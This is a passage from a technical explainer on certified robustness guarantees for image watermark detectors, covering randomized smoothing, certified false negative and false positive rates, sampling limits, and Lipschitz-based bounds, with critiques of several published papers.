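As R grows, the lower bounds fall and the upper bounds rise until no threshold can certify every image. For example, if a watermarked image has a lower bound of 0.70 and an unwatermarked image has an upper bound of 0.77, the threshold must be 0.70 or less to certify the first and above 0.77 to certify the second.

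### Why a CFNR of 30% doesn't mean that 30% of attacks succeed

The CFNR is a share of images and doesn't depend on what attackers do. With a CFNR of 30%, an attacker who only compresses the images a little might fail on all of them, while one who exceeds R might succeed on all of them, including the certified ones.

Attackers can also choose which images to use. If an attacker wants to spread one particular fake photograph and it is certified, they can't remove the watermark without exceeding R. But an attacker who only needs a convincing picture of a flood can generate ten and keep the one whose watermark is easiest to remove. If each image has a 30% chance of being uncertified, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of the ten is uncertified is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. The CFNR weights all images equally, so it can be much lower than the share of uncertified images among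 those such an attacker uses.

### Why an uncertified image may still be safe

An image is uncertified if its bound is on the wrong side of the threshold, which can happen because a damaging perturbation exists or because the bound is too loose. Jiang and colleagues describe uncertified images as "likely to be falsely detected" under attack, but their definition doesn't support this.

Cohen and colleagues distinguish between exact and conservative certification. An exact method reports whether a damaging perturbation exists. A conservative method either proves that none exists or gives no answer, and it may give no answer even when none exists. As of 2019, nobody had shown that an exact method, such as that of Tjeng and colleagues, could handle networks with more than about 100,000 units. Methods based on noisy copies can handle much larger networks, but they are conservative.

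The certified rate can be much higher than the actual worst-case rate. For example, a decoder that outputs the true watermark for every image is useless because it flags everything, but its worst-case false negative rate is 0% for every R. With the settings above, its CFNR is still 100% once R exceeds 0.32, because 10,000 noisy copies aren't enough to rule out that the decoder behaves differently on a small fraction of noisy copies.

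To show that an uncertified image is vulnerable, someone has to find a perturbation that makes the detector misclassify it. In the ten-image example, this has happened only for image 10.

### From 1,000 test images to all images

The certified rates cover every perturbation smaller than R, but only for the images in the test set. For other images they're estimates, with the same sampling error as any other test result. For the 1,000 images of each kind that Jiang and colleagues tested per dataset, the 95% confidence intervals are:

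| Uncertified images in the test set | Rate in the test set | Rate among all images of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| 300 of 1,000 | 30% | 27% to 33% |
| 50 of 1,000 | 5% | 3.7% to 6.5% |
| 0 of 1,000 | 0% | 0% to 0.37% |

The last row matters most for the CFPR, because a detector that checks millions of photographs needs a very low false positive rate. Even if all 1,000 unwatermarked images are certified, the CFPR for unwatermarked images in general could be 0.37%. That is more than 20 times the 0.016% that the coin-flip formula gives without an attack.

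*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), a benchmark of watermarks for images, audio and video, is also too small to demonstrate its target for the ordinary false positive rate, which is at most 1 in 1,000. Using the same kind of interval, it calculates that a detector would have to process 3,688 independent sources without a false positive, far more than the benchmark contains. The compressed, shrunken and cropped versions of each image that it also tests don't count as independent sources, because several versions of one photograph provide less evidence than the same number of different photographs.

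These intervals also assume that the detector will process images of the same kind as those in the test. Jiang and colleagues took their unwatermarked images from three public datasets, COCO, ImageNet and Conceptual Captions, so a confidence interval based on them doesn't cover, for example, scanned documents or medical images. Both the CFPR and the ordinary false positive rate also depend on which watermark the provider happened to draw.

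The certificates rely on random noise, so each bound is correct with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty. *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops guarantees that don't involve chance, argues that even an error rate below 0.1% makes such certificates unsuitable for security-critical uses that need absolute guarantees. That objection is fair if someone relies on the certificate for one particular image, but the error makes little difference to a rate calculated from 1,000 images. On average, at most one of those images has a wrong bound, and the probability that more than five do is below 1 in 1,000. Adding half a percentage point to the CFNR would cover this error, while the sampling error for a CFNR of 30% is about three percentage points in either direction.

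### Detectors that also flag very low bitwise accuracy

An unwatermarked image is as unlikely to match none of the watermark's 30 bits as to match all of them, so matching none is also a sign that the image once had a watermark. This can happen if a removal attack goes too far and flips nearly every bit. A provider could catch such attacks with a detector that flags an image if its bitwise accuracy is at least τ or at most 1 − τ. With τ = 0.83, it would flag images that match at least 25 bits or at most five.

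The CFPR formula above is wrong for this detector. It checks only that an attacker can't push an unwatermarked image up to τ, but the attacker can now also cause a false positive by pushing the image down to 1 − τ. An image is safe only if both bounds lie between the two thresholds, so the correct formula is

$$\text{two-sided CFPR} = \frac{1}{|X_n|}\sum_{x \in X_n}\mathbb{1}\left[\overline{\mathrm{BA}}(x) \ge \tau \ \text{ or } \ \underline{\mathrm{BA}}(x) \le 1-\tau\right]$$

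Suppose an unwatermarked photograph has a lower bound of 0.13 and an upper bound of 0.70. The original formula counts it as certified because 0.70 is below 0.83. But under the two-sided formula it is uncertified, because 0.13 is below 0.17. The original formula could therefore give a two-sided detector a CFPR below its true worst-case rate, in which case the CFPR would no longer be a guarantee.

The original CFNR remains valid. A two-sided detector flags every image that the one-sided detector flags, so it can't miss more watermarked images. The CFNR may be slightly too high, because it counts as misses the images that the two-sided detector would catch at the low end.

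Under the coin-flip assumption, the false positive rate without an attack doubles from 1.6 to about 3.2 in 10,000. The CFPR can rise by more or less than this, depending on how far the lower bounds extend.

### Certified accuracy and certified radius

Most research on certification is about classifiers in general and uses different measures. An item's certified radius is the perturbation size up to which the classifier's answer provably stays the same. Cohen and colleagues define the certified accuracy at radius *r* as the share of test items that the classifier gets right and whose answer provably doesn't change under any perturbation smaller than *r*. When the proof relies on random noise, they call the result "approximate" certified accuracy, because a few of the certificates may be wrong.

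The detector's answer has to be correct as well as stable. If a detector misses a watermarked image without an attack, the image can still have a large certified radius, but this only proves that the detector will keep missing it under any perturbation within that radius.

For a watermark detector, the CFNR at R is 1 minus the certified accuracy at R on watermarked images, and the CFPR at R is 1 minus the certified accuracy at R on unwatermarked images. Jiang and colleagues fix R and calculate a lower bound on the bitwise accuracy. One could also fix τ and find the largest R at which the lower bound is still at least τ. For a watermarked image that the detector flags, this largest R is the certified radius. The CFNR at R is then the share of watermarked images that the detector misses or whose certified radius is smaller than R.

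A single certified accuracy for watermarked and unwatermarked images together can hide a high error rate on one kind. If 90% of the test images are unwatermarked, a detector with a CFPR of 1% and a CFNR of 61% has a certified accuracy of 93%. Reporting the two rates separately avoids this problem.

Certified accuracy also combines two kinds of failure, so the shortfall from 100% doesn't measure vulnerability to attack. One of the classifiers that Cohen and colleagues trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, had a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5. Its accuracy without an attack was 67%, so the remaining 51% consists of the 33% of images that it got wrong anyway and another 18% that it got right but the method couldn't certify.

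Their best results at larger radii were 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0, but they chose the best noise level for each radius, so no single classifier achieved all of these. The classifier with 12% at a radius of 3.0 used four times as much noise as the one with 49% at 0.5, and its accuracy without an attack was only 44%. Certified error rates at different values of R should likewise come from the same version of a detector, because a provider can deploy only one version at a time.

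### The same bounds in out-of-distribution detection

Researchers used attacks and proofs to bound a worst-case value from both sides in out-of-distribution detection before anyone applied the idea to watermarks. In out-of-distribution detection, a classifier has to recognize images that don't belong to any of its categories. For example, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, should reject a photograph of a house number. A common approach is to accept an image if the classifier is confident about its category and reject it otherwise. An attacker can try to alter an unfamiliar image so that the classifier becomes confident, much as a forger alters an unwatermarked image so that the detector flags it.

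These researchers usually measure performance by the AUC, the same measure as the AUROC above. Here it is the probability that the classifier is more confident about a random familiar image *x* than about a random unfamiliar image *z*. Meinke and colleagues define the worst-case AUC for an ℓ∞ limit ε as

$$\text{worst-case AUC} = \Pr\left[h(x) > \max_{\|z'-z\|_\infty \le \epsilon} h(z')\right]$$

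where *h* is the confidence. As in the worst-case error rates, the maximum is separate for each unfamiliar image. The familiar images stay unaltered.

The maximum is too hard to compute, so Meinke and colleagues bound it from both sides. They run several attacks on each unfamiliar image and use the highest confidence they find, which gives the adversarial AUC. They also calculate a confidence that no allowed perturbation can exceed, which gives the guaranteed AUC. Since a high AUC is good and a high error rate is bad, the order is reversed:

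$$\text{guaranteed AUC} \le \text{worst-case AUC} \le \text{adversarial AUC}$$

In a test on CIFAR-10 images and house numbers from the SVHN dataset, with ε = 0.01, the detector ProoD had an AUC of 98.3% without an attack. Its adversarial AUC was 54.1% and its guaranteed AUC was 53.3%, so the worst-case AUC is known to within 0.8 percentage points and is only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

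An AUC doesn't show how many errors a detector makes at a particular threshold. Meinke and colleagues also set each detector's threshold so that it accepted 95% of the familiar images, and calculated the share of house numbers that it wrongly accepted. This is the closest equivalent to the CFPR in their work:

| Detector | No attack | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProoD | 9.1% | 100% | 100% |
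| ProoD's certified component alone | 76.9% | 84.2% | 84.9% |
| GOOD, an earlier method | 26.8% | 48.8% | 100% |

The attack on ProoD succeeded on essentially every image, so its worst-case rate is essentially equal to its certified rate of 100%. GOOD has the same certified rate, but its worst-case rate could be anywhere from 48.8% to 100%. Of the three detectors, only the certified component has a certified rate below 100%, but it also has the highest error rate without an attack.

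A detector without any proof has a guaranteed AUC of 0%, however well it performs under attack. Meinke and colleagues tested two such detectors, both trained with ACET, a form of adversarial training, but with different network architectures and training images. On CIFAR-10 and house numbers, one had an adversarial AUC of 87.6% and the other 4.6%. The attacks showed that the second was nearly defenceless. The first may be robust, or it may be vulnerable to an attack that nobody has tried.

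*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020), which introduced GOOD, reports even closer bounds for an easier task. For a classifier trained on house numbers and tested with photographs of objects, the adversarial AUC was 97.7% and the guaranteed AUC was 97.3%. However, the adversarial AUC is based on attacks on only 1,000 of the photographs, while the guaranteed AUC covers the full test set. The 0.4-point difference is small enough that the choice of photographs could have affected it noticeably.

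A valid guaranteed AUC cannot be higher than the AUC under an actual attack on the same detector and images within the same limit, so comparing the two can reveal mistakes. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) lists a guaranteed AUC of 97.63% and an adversarial AUC of 62.79% for a detector called ATOM, both for an ℓ∞ limit of 0.01. Either at least one of these numbers is wrong, or they don't refer to the same test. Another table in the paper gives a different ATOM model a guaranteed AUC of 0%, as expected for a method that comes without a proof.

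## How the guarantee for a single image is computed

Jiang and colleagues compute the lower and upper bounds on an image's bitwise accuracy using randomized smoothing, which replaces the detector with one that is easier to analyse. The new detector runs the ordinary decoder on many noisy copies of the image and combines the results. Its output provably changes only slowly as the image changes, whatever decoder it uses.

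### Voting on noisy copies

The simplest version, from Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!*, smooths the detector's verdict:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every brightness value in each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
2. Run the decoder on each copy and compute the bitwise accuracy. The copy passes if its accuracy is at least τ.
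3. Flag the image if more than half of the copies pass.

Jiang and colleagues use σ = 0.1, which typically changes a brightness value by about 25 of the 255 steps between black and white. The noise is easy to see, but only the decoder receives the noisy copies.

In an image with 49,152 brightness values, this noise has an ℓ2 norm of about 22, while the method can certify perturbations with norms only up to about 0.3. Cohen and colleagues suggest thinking of the large random changes as drowning out the small deliberate one.

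### Why a small shift changes the vote only a little

The noisy copies form a cloud of points centred on the image. If an attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image, the whole cloud moves by δ. When δ is small, the two clouds overlap heavily, so the share of copies that pass can't change much, and the proof bounds this change.

An attacker's shift δ of norm 0.3 moves the cloud of noisy copies by three standard deviations in the direction of δ, even though the noise has norm 22. The noise spreads over 49,152 directions, so it moves a typical copy by only 0.1 along any single one.

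Let u be a copy's position along δ, measured from the original image in standard deviations, and let s = ‖δ‖₂/σ be the size of the shift on the same scale. The shift multiplies the density of copies at position u by

$$\exp\left(su - \tfrac{1}{2}s^2\right)$$

If s = 1, copies at u = 2 become 4.5 times as common, and copies at u = −1 become about a fifth as common.

Suppose that 1% of the copies of a watermarked image fail before the attack. We don't know where in the cloud they are, so we assume the worst arrangement, in which all of them lie beyond some value of u, where the shift increases the density most. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result about the best way to tell two distributions apart, implies that no other arrangement is worse. On a bell curve, the top 1% begins at u = 2.33. A shift of one standard deviation leaves that boundary 1.33 standard deviations from the new centre, so 9.2%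 of the copies fail. After a shift of 2.33 standard deviations, half of the copies fail.

In general, if a copy passes with probability *p* before the attack, the probability afterwards is at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The image remains flagged as long as this is above one half, which is true for every perturbation with

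$$\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The right-hand side is the certified radius. With σ = 0.1, it grows slowly as *p* approaches 1:

| Copies that pass | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.128 |
| 99% | 0.233 |
| 99.9% | 0.309 |
| 99.99% | 0.372 |

For an unwatermarked photograph, the same calculation with the share of copies that fail gives the radius within which nobody can forge the watermark.

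The argument holds for any decoder. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the formula gives the largest radius that can be guaranteed without further information about the decoder, because for every perturbation larger than the radius, there is a decoder with the same *p* whose smoothed answer changes.

### Decoding bit by bit

Jiang and colleagues give three ways to smooth the decoding rather than the verdict. The first takes a separate majority vote on each bit. If bit 7 decodes to 1 in most noisy copies, the smoothed decoder outputs 1 for bit 7. Each bit *i* has its own certified radius *rᵢ* = σΦ⁻¹(*pᵢ*), where *pᵢ* is the probability that a noisy copy gives the majority value.

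The lower bound counts only the bits that are correct and provably stay correct:

$$\underline{\mathrm{BA}}(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}\left[\text{majority value of bit } i \text{ is correct}\right]\cdot\mathbb{1}\left[r_i \ge R\right]$$

The upper bound assumes that every bit ends up correct except those that provably stay wrong:

$$\overline{\mathrm{BA}}(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}\left[\text{majority value of bit } i \text{ is wrong}\right]\cdot\mathbb{1}\left[r_i \ge R\right]$$

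Suppose the vote gets 28 of 30 bits right. Of these 28 bits, 26 have a radius of at least R, and one of the two wrong bits does too. The lower bound is 26/30, or 0.87, and the upper bound is 29/30, or 0.97.

### Decoding a set of positions

The second method treats the watermark as the set of positions that hold a 1. For 10110, these are positions 1, 3 and 4, so decoding it means picking three positions out of five. A neural decoder scores how likely each position is to hold a 1. If the true watermark has *k* ones, the method picks the *k* positions with the highest scores in each noisy copy. The smoothed decoder outputs a 1 at the *k* positions that were picked most often across the copies, and a 0 everywhere else.

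The proof shows that at least *e* true positions must remain among the *k*, whatever the perturbation. A true position can drop out only if a false one overtakes it. The calculation compares how far an attack could lower the true positions with how far it could raise the false ones. It also accounts for each copy having exactly *k* picks, which limits how far several false positions can rise together.

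Each true position that drops out makes two bits wrong, because a 0 appears where a 1 belongs and a 1 appears somewhere else. The lower bound is therefore 1 − 2(*k* − *e*)/*m*. With 15 ones among 30 bits, *e* = 13 gives 0.87, which is enough for τ = 0.83, but *e* = 12 gives only 0.80. The upper bound follows in the same way from the number of false positions that must remain.

### Taking the median bitwise accuracy

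A detector needs only the bitwise accuracy of the decoded watermark, so the third method computes this accuracy for every noisy copy and takes the median. It adapts a technique that *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced for programs that draw boxes around objects in photographs.

With ε for the random noise, the bounds are

$$\underline{\mathrm{BA}}(x) = \sup\left\{y : \Pr\left[\mathrm{BA}(x+\varepsilon) \le y\right] \le \Phi\left(-\tfrac{R}{\sigma}\right)\right\}$$

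$$\overline{\mathrm{BA}}(x) = \inf\left\{y : \Pr\left[\mathrm{BA}(x+\varepsilon) \le y\right] \ge \Phi\left(\tfrac{R}{\sigma}\right)\right\}$$

Both bounds are percentiles of the accuracies of the noisy copies. At R = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, Φ(−1) is 15.9% and Φ(1) is 84.1%, so the median accuracy after any perturbation smaller than 0.1 lies between the 15.9th and 84.1st percentiles of the accuracies before the perturbation.

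The proof applies the earlier argument to each accuracy level *y*. If *y* is below the lower bound, at most 15.9% of the copies have an accuracy of *y* or less. A shift of less than one standard deviation can raise this share to just under 50% at most. More than half of the copies therefore still have an accuracy above *y*, so the median accuracy is also above *y*.

For a fixed threshold τ, this method certifies exactly the same images as the vote on verdicts. The lower bound is at least τ if no more than a fraction Φ(−R/σ) of the copies fall below τ, which is equivalent to σΦ⁻¹(*p*) ≥ R. The practical advantage of the median version is that its bounds don't depend on τ.

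Bounds on the average accuracy are weaker than bounds on the median if the proof uses only the average. Suppose every noisy copy has 26 of 30 bits right. The average accuracy is 0.87, but it would also be 0.87 if 87% of the copies had every bit right and the rest had every bit wrong. A proof that uses only the average has to allow for the second case, so its lower bound at R = 0.1 is 0.54, compared with 0.87 for the percentile bound. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) shows that bounds on the average can also be strong if the proof uses the whole distribution of scores.

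### Why the median method uses correlations between bits

In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, the median method had lower certified false negative and false positive rates than the other two methods. They attribute this to correlations between bits.

Suppose each noisy copy has exactly four of its 30 bits wrong, but the wrong bits vary between copies, so that each bit is wrong in 13% of the copies. At R = 0.2, the bit-by-bit method can certify a bit only if it is right in at least 97.7% of the copies, so it certifies none and its lower bound is 0. It uses only how often each bit is wrong, so it has to allow for a perturbation that flips all 30 at once. The median method also uses how many bits are wrong in each copy. Since every copy has 26 correct bits, its lower bound is 0.87, and the image is certified.

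If the bits are always either all correct or all wrong, counting them together adds no information, so the two methods give almost the same bounds.

The median method isn't always better. Suppose each copy has six wrong bits, again different ones each time. The median accuracy is then 0.80, so the median detector misses the image even without an attack. But each bit is right in 80% of the copies, so the bit-by-bit vote gets all 30 bits right. At R = 0.05, a bit needs to be right in only about 71% of 10,000 copies, including a margin for chance, so the lower bound is 1. The vote does better here because it corrects the scattered errors that the median method counts. The correlations explain why the median method can win, but only experiments can show which effect is larger for a given decoder.

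### From exact probabilities to 10,000 copies

The formulas so far use exact probabilities, which nobody can calculate for a neural decoder. Jiang and colleagues estimate them from N = 10,000 noisy copies per image and allow each bound a probability α = 0.001 of being wrong.

The method sorts the 10,000 accuracies from lowest to highest. At R = 0.1, the exact lower bound is the 15.9th percentile, which should be near the 1,587th lowest value. But by chance, the sample may contain too few low values, which would make the 1,587th value too high. The number of copies at or below the true percentile has a standard deviation of about 37 and is at least 1,475 with 99.9% confidence, so the 1,475th lowest value is a safe lower bound.

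| R | Exact percentile for the lower bound | Lower bound with 10,000 copies | Failing copies allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 1,475th lowest | 1,474 |
| 0.2 | 2.3% | 183rd lowest | 182 |
| 0.3 | 0.13% | 4th lowest | 3 |
| above 0.32 | below 0.07% | none | none |

The last column gives the same rule in terms of verdicts. A watermarked image is certified at R = 0.1 if at most 1,474 of its 10,000 noisy copies fall below τ. The upper and lower bounds are symmetric, so an unwatermarked photograph is certified at R = 0.1 if at most 1,474 of its copies reach τ.

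Here is an invented example of a watermarked image:

| Matching bits | Copies | Copies with this many or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 23 or fewer | 20 | 20 |
| 24 | 80 | 100 |
| 25 | 200 | 300 |
| 26 | 600 | 900 |
| 27 | 1,100 | 2,000 |
| 28 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| 29 | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| 30 | 3,000 | 10,000 |

The median copy has 29 matching bits, an accuracy of 0.97. At R = 0.1, the lower bound is the 1,475th lowest value, which is 27 bits, or 0.90. At R = 0.2, the bound is 25 bits, just enough for τ = 0.83. At R = 0.3, it is 23 bits or fewer, and the image is no longer certified. With 100 failing copies, the certified radius is about 0.22. If the provider knew that the true share of failing copies was exactly 1%, the radius would be 0.23, so sampling reduces it only slightly here.

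In their preprint, Jiang and colleagues write that they sort the accuracies in descending order, but their formulas only make sense with ascending order, which Chiang and colleagues use. In descending order, the "lower bound" at R = 0.1 would be one of the highest accuracies and lie above the median.

The formulas for the ranks are also off by one in both papers, because they add up binomial probabilities from 1 to *j* instead of from 0 to *j* − 1. For the lower bound, this is harmless at the values of R in the table, where the formula gives the 1,474th value instead of the 1,475th, and the 3rd instead of the 4th. For the upper bound, the error can make the result too low. At R = 0.3, the formula gives the 5th highest value instead of the 4th, which can be wrong with a probability of 0.26% instead of 0.1%. Above R = 0.32, no value is a safe upper bound, but the formula still returns the highest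 one. At R = 0.4, that bound could be wrong with a probability of 73%. The code behind the published results may differ from the printed formulas.

### The largest perturbation that sampling can certify

The limit of 0.32 exists because up to 0.07% of all possible copies might fail even if all 10,000 sampled copies pass. The guarantee must hold even if these failures are in the worst place, where a shift of 3.2 standard deviations would make them a majority.

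More copies raise the limit, but only slowly. For σ = 0.1 and α = 0.001, it is:

| Noisy copies per image | Largest R that can be certified |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.150 |
| 1,000 | 0.246 |
| 10,000 | 0.320 |
| 100,000 | 0.381 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.435 |

Certifying R = 1 would take about 10²⁴ copies. For the bit-by-bit method with 10,000 copies, the limit is slightly lower, at 0.308, because all 30 estimates have to be right at once, so each gets only a thirtieth of the allowed error.

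The limit is proportional to σ, but more noise also makes the watermark harder to decode, so more copies fail. Cohen and colleagues show that doubling an image's width and height lets a detector average each block of four pixels, which halves the noise. The detector can then use twice the σ with the same accuracy, which doubles the limit. But the larger image has four times as many values, so a perturbation with twice the norm changes each value by the same typical amount.

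Ordinary training includes hardly any images with this much noise, so the decoder may fail on most noisy copies even if it reads clean images perfectly. To prevent this, Jiang and colleagues add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the watermarked images during training. Chiang and colleagues avoid retraining by running a program that removes the noise before the image reaches their object detector. The guarantee still holds because the proof treats everything after the noise is added as one function. Removing the noise raised the detector's average precision, a combined measure of missed and false detections, from 9% to 32% without an attack.

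Zhang and colleagues found that training with noise can make the pattern an encoder adds to an image carry more of the watermark message. An attacker who estimates this pattern from one watermarked image and adds it to another image can then forge the watermark more easily. A certificate against forgery within R doesn't rule out this attack if the pattern is larger than R.

### What 99.9% confidence means

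The confidence level refers to the random noise in the calculation. If a provider computed the lower bound for one image many times with new noise, at most 1 in 1,000 of the results would be too high.

At most one wrong bound is expected among 1,000 images, but the probability of at least one can be as high as 63%. Jiang and colleagues used three datasets, each with 1,000 watermarked and 1,000 unwatermarked images, so up to six wrong bounds would be normal.

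Few of these would lead to a false certificate, where an image is certified even though a damaging perturbation exists within R. A safe image can't get a false certificate, and a clearly vulnerable image almost never does. If 20% of all possible noisy copies of an image fail, the sample should contain about 2,000 failures. Certifying the image at R = 0.1 would require at most 1,474, which is 13 standard deviations lower. Almost all false certificates therefore go to images whose true share of failing copies is only slightly above 15.9%.

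A provider who wants 99.9% confidence that all 1,000 certificates are right can set α to one in a million. This lowers the largest certifiable R from 0.320 to 0.299. At R = 0.1, the number of failing copies allowed drops from 1,474 to about 1,414. However, no value of α protects a provider who reruns the calculation on a borderline image until it passes, because each run is another chance of a false certificate.

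### The cost in decoder runs

Certifying an image takes 10,000 runs of the decoder, compared with one run for ordinary detection. Certifying the 6,000 test images of Jiang and colleagues therefore takes 60 million runs for each combination of noise level and training method. The same runs can be reused for every R, but a new σ requires new copies of each image. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies and needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph with a 2019 setup.

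Everyday detection can use fewer copies, because it only has to check whether more than half of them pass. With 100 copies, the classifier of Cohen and colleagues took 0.15 seconds per photograph. It returned no answer when the vote was too close, which happened for 12% of photographs with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

An attacker can create close votes. The certificate guarantees only that more than half of all possible copies still pass after the attack. If the attacker gets that share down to 50.1%, a detector that uses 100 copies will miss the image almost half the time, even though the image is certified. Cohen and colleagues point out that a provider could certify a smaller radius within which the vote stays clear. For example, at σ = 0.1, reducing the radius by 0.04 keeps the share of passing copies at 65% or more, so a detector that uses 100 copies misses fewer than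 1 in 500 such images. With 10,000 copies, reducing the radius by 0.004 gives similar reliability.

The detector also has to draw new noise for every image it checks. If it reused the same 100 noise patterns, an attacker who learned them could tailor the perturbation to them, and the vote would no longer fairly represent all possible copies.

### Guarantees from Lipschitz constants

Another way to get a guarantee is to limit how strongly each part of the system can amplify a change. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. When functions are applied one after another, the product of their constants is a Lipschitz constant for the whole chain.

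*On the Intrinsic Limited Robustness of Latent-Based Watermarking* (Yeh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to watermarks in diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and refining it step by step. Latent-based watermarks hide a pattern in the model's internal representation of the image, often in the starting noise. To check an image, the detector runs the steps backwards to estimate the pattern, then measures how far the estimate is from the true pattern. It flags the image if this distance is at most a limit *d*.

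The recovery is imperfect even for an unedited image, and the proof allows for an error of size *r*. If an edit T changes images by less than L_gen·*r*, then

$$\text{distance from the true pattern} \le L_{\text{det}}\,(1 + L_T)\,L_{\text{gen}}\,r$$

where L_gen, L_det and L_T are the Lipschitz constants of generation, detection and the edit. If the right-hand side is at most *d*, the detector will certainly flag the edited image. Rearranging gives the largest constant an edit can have and still be covered:

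$$L_T \le \frac{d}{L_{\text{det}}\,L_{\text{gen}}\,r} - 1$$

The constant alone doesn't measure how much damage an edit does. Painting every image black has a constant of 0 because all the outputs are identical, which is why the theorem also limits the size of the change.

Unlike randomized smoothing, this approach needs no noisy copies, and its guarantee doesn't depend on chance. It also applies to the unmodified detector. But multiplying the constants assumes that every part amplifies the same change as much as it can. Three parts that can each double a change have a combined constant of 8, even if no actual change grows by more than a factor of 3. Yeh and colleagues find that generation and its reversal both have constants above 1. If L_det·L_gen were 8, *d* would have to be at least 16 times *r* to cover even an edit that leaves the image unchanged, which has a constant of 1. Cohen and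 colleagues describe guarantees based on the Lipschitz constants of whole networks as very loose for networks that can represent complicated functions.

Randomized smoothing also gives a Lipschitz constant, but it comes from the noise, not the network. If *p* is the probability that a noisy copy passes, Φ⁻¹(*p*) changes by at most 1/σ times the size of the perturbation. With σ = 0.1, the constant is 10 regardless of how many layers the decoder has.

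### Why a weak guarantee doesn't prove fragility

Yeh and colleagues conclude from their theory and experiments that latent-based watermarks have inherently limited robustness. The inequality alone can't establish this, because it only limits how far the recovered pattern can move. Even if that limit is larger than *d*, the pattern might move much less. Their theorem that the pattern changes under rotation, scaling and shifting doesn't establish it either, because the detector tolerates changes up to *d*. The evidence that edits defeat these watermarks has to come from the experiments.

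The same is true of randomized smoothing. Cohen and colleagues construct a case in which the smoothed answer can never change but the certified radius is almost zero. In a version with σ = 0.1, the image is a single brightness value, which for simplicity can be any number. The decoder fails on every copy within 0.067 of the original value and passes all others. At the original value, 49.6% of the copies fail, so the image just passes the vote. Any perturbation moves the copies away from the failing range, so more of them pass. No perturbation can therefore change the answer, yet the formula gives a radius of 0.1 × Φ⁻¹(0.504), or 0.001. The formula uses only the share of copies that fail, so the radius has to hold even in the worst case, where all the failures lie on one side of the image, although here they lie on both sides.

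Real systems can have a large gap too. The smoothed object detector of Chiang and colleagues had an average precision of 32% without an attack, but they could certify an average precision of only about 4% for perturbations with norms below 0.36. When they attacked the detector within this limit, the share of objects it found fell by 1.1%. They infer that the bound is probably quite loose. The attack may also have been weak, since it ran for 20 steps and estimated the direction of each step from only five noisy copies.

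## Certified error rates found in experiments

Jiang and colleagues computed certified error rates for images from Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and DALL-E. For each generator, they trained a HiDDeN encoder and decoder on 10,000 of its images and tested them on 1,000 watermarked and 1,000 unwatermarked images.

The researchers plotted the CFNR and CFPR as curves against the perturbation limit R but gave no values in the text, so their findings are about which curve is lower. They used the median method in all their other experiments because it had the lowest certified rates.

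### Training the decoder on noisy images

Jiang and colleagues compared standard training with training on noisy watermarked images. Training with noise gave a much lower CFNR and a slightly lower CFPR.

The encoder could have achieved the same improvement by making the watermark more visible. To rule this out, the researchers gave image quality more weight when training with noise, so that both watermarks were about equally faint. The similarity between original and watermarked images, measured by SSIM (which equals 1 for identical images), averaged 0.941 for training with noise and 0.943 for standard training.

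They don't explain why the CFPR improved so little, but it may have been low already. Suppose noise disrupts a decoder so badly that every bit it reads from a noisy copy is a coin flip. The detector then misses every watermarked image, and the CFNR is 100%. But only about 1.6 in 10,000 noisy copies of an unwatermarked photograph match 25 or more bits, and the method certifies the photograph at R = 0.2 if up to 182 of 10,000 do. The CFPR would be 0% at R = 0.2 and only about 8% at R = 0.3. A low CFPR is therefore informative only alongside the same detector's CFNR.

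Zhang and colleagues found that training with noise can make watermarks easier to forge, and they added a training penalty to counteract this. Their certified watermark had similar certified accuracy with and without the penalty, so certified accuracy doesn't reveal whether a watermark is easier to forge. The average certified accuracy for added noise was 99.57%, which can't be compared with a CFNR at a particular R because it combines several datasets and models.

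### Choosing the noise level and the threshold

Jiang and colleagues also varied σ, the standard deviation of the noise that the detector adds, and found that a middle value worked best. Three example values show why:

| σ | Largest R that 10,000 copies can certify | Failing copies allowed at R = 0.1 | Failing copies allowed at R = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.16 | 2.3% | cannot certify |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
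| 0.2 | 0.64 | 30.9% | 15.9% |

The percentages leave out the small margin for sampling error. More noise increases both the number of copies that are allowed to fail and the number that do. At σ = 0.2, the noise typically changes a brightness value by 51 of the 255 steps, twice as much as in the decoder's training. The best σ depends on how quickly the decoder's accuracy falls as noise increases and on the R that the provider wants to certify.

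The detection threshold τ trades CFNR against CFPR, as described earlier. The default of 25 matching bits leaves a margin of five bits for removal and ten for forgery. A threshold of 22 would change these margins to eight and seven bits. But if each bit independently has a 50% chance of matching, the detector would then flag 0.8% of unaltered photographs, 50 times as many as with 25 bits. The provider therefore has to keep the threshold high even if nobody tries to forge a watermark.

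### Certified rates and measured rates

Jiang and colleagues also attacked the ordinary and smoothed detectors in four ways, trying both to remove and to forge watermarks. The smoothed detector they attacked used 100 noisy copies instead of the 10,000 used for certification. It was also two-sided, so it flagged images with very low bitwise accuracy too.

The simplest attack was JPEG compression. As the quality setting dropped from 99 to 20, the ordinary detector's false negative rate rose to 25%, while the smoothed detector's stayed close to 0%. Compression never forged a watermark.

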